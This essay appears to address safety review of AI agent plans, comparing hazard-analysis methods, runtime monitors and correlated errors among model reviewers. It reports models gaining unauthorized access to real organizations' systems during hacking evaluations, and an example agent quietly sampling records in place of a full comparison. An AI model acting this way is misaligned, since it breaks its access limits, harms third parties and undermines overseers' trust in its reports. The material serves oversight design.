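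Management of change connects these checks to the original study by having the plant consider, before it alters equipment or a procedure, whether the change undermines the study's assumptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, US nuclear plants must assess possible harm to safety and security before making such changes, including changes to what operators do. A company should likewise revisit its design-time analysis when it gives an agent a new tool.

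### The nuclear maintenance rule

US nuclear plants must also assess risk before maintenance. Their licences are based on analyses done at the design stage, which show, among other things, that the plant can withstand a single failure. But according to *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule* (1997), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, many plants were doing a lot of maintenance while running, with several pieces of equipment out of service at once. This could cause brief spikes in risk even when a plant was following every regulation.

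At that time, the rule said only that plants "should" assess the combined effect of equipment being out of service. All the plants inspected had a programme for doing so, but only five of the first 21 inspections found no weaknesses. Another five found that staff had failed to assess some of the maintenance, and the other 11 found weaknesses but no missed assessments. At two of the sites with missed assessments, staff had apparently failed to do them in isolated cases. At two others, new work came up after staff had fixed or analysed the schedule. The fifth site relied on a table of combinations analysed in advance, which didn't include some of the equipment that was out of service.

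In 1999 the NRC made the assessment compulsory. Plants must now "assess and manage the increase in risk" before maintenance (NRC, *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*). They may leave equipment out of the assessment if a risk-informed evaluation has shown it to be unimportant to safety.

Inspectors can calculate how much risk a job added. The formula in the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) takes the yearly rate of core damage during the job, subtracts the rate with no maintenance, and multiplies the difference by the share of the year that the job lasts. Suppose the rate is normally 1 in 100,000 per year but rises to 1 in 1,000 while two pumps are out of service. If the job takes 24 hours, the added probability is:

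(0.001 − 0.00001) × 24 ÷ 8,760 = 0.0000027

That is about 2.7 in a million. Finishing in six hours would reduce it to about 0.7 in a million, below one of the thresholds the NRC uses to grade inadequate assessments. Analysing each plan can therefore reduce risk without cancelling the job. In the database plan, the company could similarly shorten the time between the copy and the redirect, so fewer orders reach only the old server.

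### When a check becomes paperwork

The NRC's staff recognized in 1997 that requiring plants to assess risk before starting work wouldn't ensure that the assessments were good. A plant could use a poor method and still comply.

People may also complete a form without thinking about the hazard. In *The introduction of a safety checklist in two UK hospital emergency departments*, a nurse called the checklist "another box to tick". Staff had already recorded the same observations on another chart, and they treated the checklist as optional when the department was busy. *Applications, Shortcomings, and New Advances of Job Safety Analysis (JSA)*, a systematic review, found that the most frequently mentioned drawback of the method was that it is tedious and time-consuming.

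In *Should We Cut the Cards?*, Havinga, Shire and Rae examined "Take 5" cards, on which workers tick off five safety items just before a task. They concluded that the cards are ineffective and add to "safety clutter", according to *Take-5 Checklist* (2022), a blog post by the software company ecoPortal. Dunham's *Failing to check the box* lists the reasons they discuss for using the cards, including planning the work and demonstrating due diligence. A card can demonstrate due diligence even if the worker ticked every item without checking it, which may help explain why companies keep using the cards.

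Written checks sometimes seem to help. In *Mishaps and unsafe conditions in recreational scuba diving and pre-dive checklist use*, divers with a written checklist reported 69% fewer major mishaps than other divers, after adjustment for differences such as age. The plausible range was wide, from 7% to 90% fewer. Divers who used a checklist from memory did no better than those who used none. The study didn't randomly assign divers to use checklists, so the difference may arise because people who use written checklists are more careful.

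These studies cover different kinds of work, so they don't establish why some checks succeed. But a diver who finds a closed air valve learns something new and can fix it immediately, whereas the nurse was copying information she already had. In the database plan, ticking a box marked "backup complete" would repeat the tool's success message, while entering the name of the machine on which someone restored the backup would require a new fact.

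### A cheaper design-time analysis

Most software teams do no formal hazard analysis, so their reviewers have no earlier analysis to build on. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse a chat application that recommends hiking trails, to show how a language model could help such teams with STPA.

They began with 20 groups of stakeholders, including users and local businesses, and listed 145 losses that these groups might suffer. GPT-4o used the losses to generate 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, then merged them into 50 with a person supervising. Some were useful and easy to overlook, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, were missing features rather than hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense.

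The model also suggested 10 to 15 remedies for each hazard, or 500 to 750 in total. Hong and colleagues developed remedies for only three of the 50 hazards. They admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and could feel like paperwork for its own sake.

The later steps of STPA improved one of the remedies. The researchers had proposed a dashboard for monitoring the application, then realized that an operator might stop checking it after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a monthly meeting with the operator. This one example shows that the process can produce useful ideas, but without an expert analysis for comparison, it doesn't show how many hazards the process misses.

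### From constraints to tool calls

A constraint identified at design time offers no protection unless it is enforced. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose using software to check constraints whenever an agent uses a tool. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

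The researchers use an adapted form of STPA to derive two requirements. Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and everyone invited to an event must hear promptly when it changes. A language model might follow these instructions only most of the time, so the researchers translate them into rules that software outside the agent can check.

For the privacy requirement, they use information flow control. This method labels data, gives anything derived from that data an equally strict label, and uses the labels to block data from reaching certain destinations. Every detail of an event is kept private from anyone who isn't invited, so the software doesn't need to judge from the title whether an appointment is sensitive.

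The proposal has four kinds of rule. The database examples here are additions:

| Rule | Calendar agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Never put private details in an email | Never wipe a disk that holds the only backup |
| Require | Email everyone invited after changing an event | Compare the records before redirecting the application |
| Allow | Send the first email about a change without asking | Count rows without asking |
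| Confirm | Ask the user before including private information | Ask the reviewer before wiping a server |

The software needs reliable labels to apply these rules. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to have labels showing what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", and the software would then ask the user.

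They have demonstrated the idea only in a formal model. They described the tools, labels and rules in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and its software searched every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found no violations when they were included. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the participants under the rules. They haven't yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls, obtained labels from real tools or measured how often users would have to confirm something. The result also depends on the labels being correct.

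Rules that look sensible separately can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash and send emails after resolving it, so with both rules in force it could never finish its job. Their more flexible alternative is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email. Finding such a conflict at design time is much better than letting an agent get stuck halfway through a task.

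The proposal covers only agents with a narrow purpose, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. An agent that manages a company's servers has a much wider scope than a calendar assistant, but its developers could still write strict rules for a few dangerous commands, such as wiping a disk.

### Warnings while a plan runs

Another approach is to learn warning signs from past runs. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on records of about 62,000 agent runs from four benchmarks. The records show what the agent did at each step and whether it completed the task. After each step of a run, the network estimates how likely the run is to fail, for example within the next three steps.

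The researchers set the alarm to go off in about 10% of successful runs. At that setting, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. These figures are averages over several settings for how far ahead the network predicted. PrefixGuard ranked risky moments better than the four older monitoring methods the researchers tried, and its warnings came earlier.

It did best on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. When predicting three steps ahead, it caught 99.7% of failures and raised false alarms in 12.3% of successful runs. The average warning came with about 16% of the run remaining, or two to three steps in a run of average length. On WebArena's web tasks, predicting three steps ahead caught only 51% of failures, and the average warning came with under 4% of the run remaining. In the five-step database plan, even 16% of the run would be less than one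 step, so the warning might come too late to prevent the wipe.

PrefixGuard also learns only from whether a task succeeded, and an agent can succeed while doing something it shouldn't. The researchers checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules, such as cancelling an order only if it is still pending, and found violations in 21. If the company's agent moved the database and stopped the billing job, a benchmark might record that as a success too. Huang and colleagues also tested PrefixGuard on tasks that had appeared in training, so they can't say how well its warnings work on new tasks.

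About a third of the τ²-Bench test runs failed, so at these rates roughly 80% of the warnings would be right. Dangerous plans in a company should be much rarer than failures were in that test.

### Ten thousand plans a day

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 plans a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, are dangerous. An automatic reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous plans and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Each day it catches 40 dangerous plans, misses 10 and raises 995 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its 1,035 warnings are correct.

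If a person spends ten minutes on each warning, the company needs almost 22 people working eight-hour days. They would soon notice that 96% of the warnings can rightly be dismissed. Doshi and colleagues note that too many requests for confirmation lead users to stop paying attention. A person who approves every plan out of habit would let all 40 dangerous ones through.

In this example, reducing false alarms would make the reviewer's warnings more reliable than catching every dangerous plan would. If it caught all 50 dangerous plans but raised as many false alarms, less than 5% of its warnings would be right. If it caught only 40 but wrongly flagged 1% of safe plans instead of 10%, 29% of its warnings would be right. With PrefixGuard's results on τ²-Bench, less than 4% of warnings would be right if only 0.5% of runs failed. A reviewer that objected to three plans in four, as PreFlect's did,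 would send about 7,500 plans a day to people.

Human analysis of every plan would be even less practical. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* describes workshops using two methods, one taking two hours and the other six. At two hours per plan, 2,500 teams would need a full eight-hour day to analyse 10,000 plans.

### Sorting plans by possible harm

The company could reduce this work by first sorting plans according to the worst they could do. Suppose 8,000 of the plans only read data or make changes that are easy to undo, while the other 2,000 can delete data, send money or contact customers. The reviewer examines only those 2,000. If the sorting works well, they include 45 of the 50 dangerous plans:

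| | Review every plan | Review 2,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans caught | 40 | 36 |
| Dangerous plans missed | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 995 | 196 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 4% | 16% |
| People needed to check warnings | 22 | 5 |

The company misses four more dangerous plans but needs 17 fewer people. It could use some of them to examine the 2,000 plans more thoroughly, which might catch more than four of the others. This would be a good trade if the sorting is accurate, but several things can go wrong:

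- **The commands look harmless.** Saving a backup is normally safe, so a program that looks for words such as "wipe" would pass a plan to save it on the old server's disk.
- **The harm comes from a combination.** One plan saves the only backup on a disk, and another wipes that disk a week later. A reviewer who sees only the second plan may not know about the backup. The nuclear plant with the incomplete table had a similar problem, because the combined risk was much higher than the table implied.
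- **The same command does different harm in different places.** Deleting a table does little damage on a test server but could be disastrous on the live one.
- **The sorter underestimates the harm.** In the car study by Wu and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning wrongly gave 41% of the riskier cases the lowest level. At that rate, about 20 of the company's 50 dangerous plans would never reach the reviewer.

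The planner shouldn't be the only one to sort its own plan, because any false belief behind the plan would affect the sorting too. The company could instead sort by what the agent has permission to do. An agent without permission to delete anything can't wipe a server, even if its plan includes that step.

Checking a random sample of the 8,000 unreviewed plans would also help, but it would usually miss rare dangerous plans. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2000) has inspectors sample about five to eight maintenance activities, which can reveal a problem that affects many jobs. But if only five of the 8,000 plans were dangerous, a daily sample of 100 would have about a 6% chance of including one. The company would learn more by tracing each incident back to the category it had assigned the plan.

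### When the plan changes

The main argument for design-time analysis is that the company can still change the system. It can take away the agent's permission to wipe disks, or add the command the STPA found was missing, which would let the reviewer stop the executor. It also does the analysis once instead of 10,000 times a day. But the results go out of date as people add programs and servers, and nobody can list in advance every condition a plan will meet.

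Per-plan analysis can account for those conditions, including an undocumented billing job, if the reviewer has the connection log and time to read it. However, the people who want the work done are already waiting for the reviewer's decision. The reviewer is also more likely to correct the plan than to question why the agent can wipe servers.

A design-time analysis and a per-plan review can each supply what the other lacks. For example, the design-time analysts can require someone to check several weeks of connections to a server before any agent wipes it. The plan's reviewer then only has to read the connection log, and doesn't need to think of checking it. But if reviewers assume that the design-time analysis covered everything, they may stop looking for hazards it missed.

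Any review of a plan before it runs is also open to the objection that a long plan may change after approval. If an agent has a 2% chance of having to depart from a 40-step plan at each step, it would carry out the whole plan as approved only about 45% of the time.

Nuclear plants have the same problem when unexpected work comes up. The NRC considers it a deficiency if a plant doesn't update its assessment after conditions change, but it doesn't want a new assessment to delay workers who are restoring equipment. An agent needs a similar exception, because stopping can be dangerous too. If the company blocks customer orders during the database move and the agent stops to ask for approval, customers can't order until the reviewer answers.

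The company could therefore divide a long plan into stages and approve each one separately, with breaks where waiting does no harm. In the database move, the agent could wait indefinitely before the company blocks orders, or after the redirect while the old server is still intact. Between those points, it should have an approved way to undo its changes and let customers order again.

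## Failures that the methods systematically miss

Reviewers miss some hazards by chance, such as when a tired reviewer skips a row of the worksheet, and another reviewer may well catch those. An extra reviewer helps much less with hazards that are missed because of how the methods work.

### The argument from incomplete descriptions

The argument that there must be such hazards has three parts:

1. Each method generates possible failures from a description of a plan or system.
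2. If the description leaves out a fact, the method generates no failures from that fact.
3. More work on the same description therefore can't find a hazard that depends on the missing fact.

The claim that every method starts from a description fits the engineering methods well. An FMEA needs a list of parts or steps, a HAZOP needs a design intent, and an STPA needs a control structure. The claim fits the premortem less well because participants also draw on their own memories. The clerk from accounts brought up the invoices, which the plan doesn't mention. The claim would hold if we counted everything the participants know as part of the description, but then the description would depend on who was invited.

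A fact missing from the plan's description can still come up in a review, because general knowledge lets reviewers question the description as well as work from it. For example, an experienced administrator knows that old databases often have forgotten users, so they can ask what else reads the database even if nothing in the plan hints at other users. The HAZOP guide word "as well as" can lead to the same question, and so can noticing during an STPA that there is no feedback about other programs.

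General knowledge covers only the omissions that are common enough for people to know about. Few reviewers would think to ask whether the old server also controlled the lock on the warehouse door. Questions also take time, and a reviewer could ask dozens about each step. Most importantly, the answers aren't in the plan, so someone has to look at the server or find a person who knows.

The conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form. Studying the same description further can raise more questions about what is missing, but it can't answer them. At some point a reviewer will learn more by reading the server's logs than by spending more time on the plan.

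A similar problem occurs in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares their outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that all the teams work from one specification, so they tend to misread its unclear passages in the same way. It cites Bishop, who identifies omissions and ambiguities in the specification as an important source of shared faults. It also cites Hatton's finding that several versions can make a system more reliable even when their faults aren't independent. It seems reasonable to expect a similar benefit from having several reviewers for one plan.

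All of this assumes that the gaps are accidental, but a planner that writes its plan to pass review can leave out exactly what a reviewer would object to.

### Six kinds of failure that escape

The undocumented billing job is an example of a fact outside the boundary of the description. A premortem comes nearest to finding it, if someone in the room depends on the invoices. But identifying the program requires evidence from the server that covers a long enough period. Someone who checks the connections on one randomly chosen day has about a 3% chance of seeing a monthly job. A week's log raises the chance to 23%, and a 31-day log must include at least one run. A yearly job would have only about a one in 12 chance of appearing in that log.

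The methods miss combinations of failures because analysts usually consider one failure at a time, and there are too many combinations to examine them all. Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the company blocks customers from writing data during the move and has the agent compare all the records afterwards. If the block doesn't cover the mobile app, the comparison should reveal the difference. If the agent runs the comparison too early, no harm follows as long as nobody is writing data. If both happen, orders customers place through the app after the comparison disappear with the old server. A fault tree for lost orders comes closest to catching this, but the analyst still has to know that the app and the website connect separately.

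A plan can also do harm by succeeding. Suppose the company hasn't yet deleted the records of some former customers who asked it to, and the new server also supplies addresses for its newsletter. If the database is copied perfectly, the company will send advertising to these customers. As with the wipe in step 5, there is no failed step for an FMEA to find and no deviation for a HAZOP to find, so STPA comes closest to catching the problem.

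In other cases everyone knows the facts but nobody regards the outcome as a loss. The old server holds a log of who changed each customer record and when, and the administrator knows the wipe will delete it. If a customer later disputes a debt in court, that log could be the company's only evidence, but "lost evidence" isn't on the company's list of losses. A company lawyer would probably have added it. A premortem with a wide range of participants is the best of the four methods here, because participants can bring up a loss without having to fit it into a list. An STPA team could get a similar benefit by starting with a long list of stakeholders, as Hong and colleagues did for their hiking application.

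Some hazards build up over many individually harmless plans. Suppose the company's agents save a 40-gigabyte backup before every major change, and they make 25 such changes a day. The backups use one terabyte a day, so a 20-terabyte disk fills up in 20 days. The next program that tries to write to the disk fails, and it could be the one that takes orders. A reviewer would have been right to approve each of the 500 plans. No per-plan analysis can find this hazard unless the reviewer also sees the total. A design-time STPA comes closest to catching it, because it can lead to a limit on backup space and make someone responsible for enforcing that limit.

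Finally, the executor may depart from the plan the reviewer approved. Suppose the plan requires a comparison of all one million records, but this is slow, so the agent compares a random sample of 1,000. If 50 records have the wrong address, the sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of them, so the agent will probably report, truthfully, that the comparison found no differences. Procedural HAZOP comes closest to catching this, because "partly done" describes the departure. But a reviewer can't list every way an agent might improvise, so the company also needs a record of what the agent did.

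The table compares the methods on all six. It is based on how each procedure works, since the experiments on these methods didn't sort hazards this way.

| What the analysis misses | Premortem | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the boundary | Nearest, if a participant depends on the fact | Little help | Can raise the question with "as well as" | Can show that feedback is missing |
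| Combinations of failures | Sometimes, as part of a participant's story | Little help without a fault tree, which comes nearest | Little help, since it takes one deviation at a time | Some help, since a scenario can include several conditions |
| Harm from a plan that succeeds | Sometimes | Little help | Little help | Nearest |
| Losses nobody listed | Nearest, with varied participants | Little help | Little help | Only if the analyst returns to the list of losses |
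| Effects that build up | Some help, if the leader sets the failure months ahead | Little help | Little help | Nearest, at design time |
| Departures from the plan | Sometimes | Covers steps that fail | Nearest, in its procedural form | Covers safe commands carried out badly |

### Reviewers who miss the same hazards

A company might add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if they tend to miss the same hazards, the share is higher. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. The share that both reviewers miss is:

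0.04 + 0.16r

The 0.16 is the 20% that each reviewer misses times the 80% that each finds. At r = 0.5, 12% of failures get past both reviewers, three times the 4% that would get past two independent reviewers. At r = 1, both miss the same 20%, so the second reviewer finds nothing that the first missed.

An incomplete description can produce a high correlation between reviewers' misses even if the reviewers think differently. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and ten of them depend on facts that the description leaves out. Each of two reviewers misses those ten plus ten of the other 90, or 20 in all. If they miss the other hazards independently, they both miss only about one of those 90. In total, both reviewers miss about 11 of the same hazards, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

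A third reviewer with the same description would reduce the 11 missed hazards to about ten, and adding more reviewers could not bring the number below that. If the company instead gave one of the first two reviewers server logs containing the facts behind five of the ten omitted hazards, the two reviewers would miss about seven in total. In this example, giving one reviewer better information helps about four times as much as adding a third reviewer.

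Language models also share errors for reasons unrelated to the description. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

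Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A company that has its two best models check each other may therefore miss errors that both make. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same error.

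Kim and colleagues measure agreement only on questions that both models get wrong. A company also needs to know how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes every case in which at least one model is wrong, so it also falls when only one model is wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two reviewers each missed 20% of hazards and their errors had that correlation, about 10% of hazards would be missed by both.

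Kohli converts the correlation into a number of "effective votes", which is how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For nine models with r = 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so nine approvals don't prove that a plan is safe. The items deliberately included many on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

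Other 2026 measurements suggest that changing models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data, and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At the 20% miss rate, two reviewers from the same family would both miss 12.5% of hazards, and two from different families would both miss 9.4%. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

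*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.24 on average between different models, and at 0.36 to 0.39 between two that differed only in their random training seed. But model family, prompt style and seed didn't fully explain the shared errors, so a company can't assume that models with different names make different errors.

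These studies tested models on choosing or judging answers, and none measured missed hazards. Writing a list of hazards gives models more room to differ, which could lower the correlation. Giving them the same incomplete plan could raise it again.

### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

A case from July 2026 shows how a false statement can remain in a description even when it would be easy to check. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were taking tests of their hacking abilities in an environment that belonged to Irregular, an outside security company. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies,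 and neither knew.

The billing job was missing from the agent's plan, whereas the tests were described as isolated when they were not. A false statement can be harder to catch than an omission because the question already seems settled, so reviewers may not ask it.

Each of the four methods could have led someone to question the isolation:

- **Premortem.** If the leader had announced that a test had harmed a real company, "it was connected to the internet" would have been an obvious explanation. If the leader had said only that the tests had failed, the team might have talked about unreliable scores instead.
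- **FMEA.** A row for the network barrier would have included "lets traffic through" as a failure mode, and the analyst would have had to name a current control. But an analyst who treated the isolation as a background fact would have had no row for the barrier.
- **HAZOP.** The node could have been the connection between the environment and the outside world, with the intent that no traffic crosses it. Even the guide word "more" would then have produced the right deviation. The team would have needed to choose a connection that supposedly didn't exist as a node.
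- **STPA.** The analyst would have asked what feedback told Anthropic and Irregular that the environment was closed. With two organizations responsible for the tests, the analyst would also have asked what each assumed about the other.

STPA seems the most likely of these methods to have caught the problem. Its normal procedure includes asking what feedback informs a controller's beliefs, so the analyst doesn't have to suspect the barrier first. An analyst who drew the whole test environment as one box could still have missed the connection. It is also easy to choose the right node or imaginary disaster after reading about the incidents.

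Anthropic's own explanation supports the view that a check was missing. The company says that carefully validating every path to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task as intended often look for other ways.

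It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than claims. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, when "You do not have internet access" would be false. The same change would improve the agent's database plan, where "The backup is on another machine" can be wrong without anyone noticing. If the plan said "Save the backup on another machine, and stop if you can't," the executor would know what to do if the assumption failed.

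Asking the right question would not have been enough. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks whether the fictional company names in its tests belong to real ones. In one test, the check missed a little-known website with the same name, and some models mistook that site for their target. The incident resulted from a combination of conditions, since the shared name would have done no harm without the open connection.

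The models' behaviour mattered too. In a September assessment, Anthropic said its July account had made overly strong claims about what the models believed. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. A perfect check of the isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it would not have revealed this bias.

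The assessment also includes an example of a shared blind spot. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Companies that use the same supplier can also share a weakness. OpenAI reported that one of its models exploited a real website because an environment supplied by Irregular was mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Irregular, one test scenario affected several of its customers. Comparing results would not have protected two AI companies against a fault in the environment they both used.

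### What could reduce the gaps

Outside reviewers don't share the plan writers' habits and loyalties, but they may rely on the same description of the plan. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Such a review can find weak arguments and contradictions, but it is unlikely to find a relevant fact that the report leaves out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

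Wider access makes an outside reviewer much more useful. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers will be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. METR is also separately investigating the hacking incidents, with access to records from outside the period in which they took place. Before that investigation had produced any findings, Anthropic was assembling records for METR and found a fourth incident in a set of tests with internet access that its first search had missed. For the database plan, the equivalent would be letting an outside reviewer log in to the old server instead of sending them the five steps.

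Using a different model as the reviewer takes little effort and is worth doing, but the measured correlations suggest the benefit is modest. In the 20% example, changing the model family caught about three more hazards in every 100. Giving the reviewing model different information, such as the server logs, would probably help more.

Incident records can add losses and combinations that nobody had imagined. Anthropic searched its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem nine days before Anthropic's announcement. But records include only what somebody noticed. Of the three organizations in the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two, and neither had detected the activity. Records can also focus too much attention on the last incident. Anthropic has added tests that cover these incidents, and it acknowledges that other gaps probably remain.

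Starting with a small, reversible step is the only one of these remedies that can work when nobody suspects the hazard. Suppose the company moves 1,000 of its customers first, keeps the old server running for the rest, and waits until the end of the month. The billing job finds no new orders for those 1,000 customers, so it sends them no invoices. The company discovers the job when it notices the 1,000 missing invoices, which it can still send late.

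A small step can miss rare problems. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 customers has about a 10% chance of showing it. A small step also doesn't help if the harm becomes visible only after the company continues, as may happen with latent failures like those in SIMMER's kitchen. Nor do small steps protect against effects that build up. Each addition to a nearly full disk can be small and reversible, but together they can fill it.

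Trials work better when someone tests for the dangerous condition directly instead of waiting for harm. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A trial of 100 runs would therefore have had less than a 1% chance of producing one. But anyone who tried to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment could have found the open connection within seconds.
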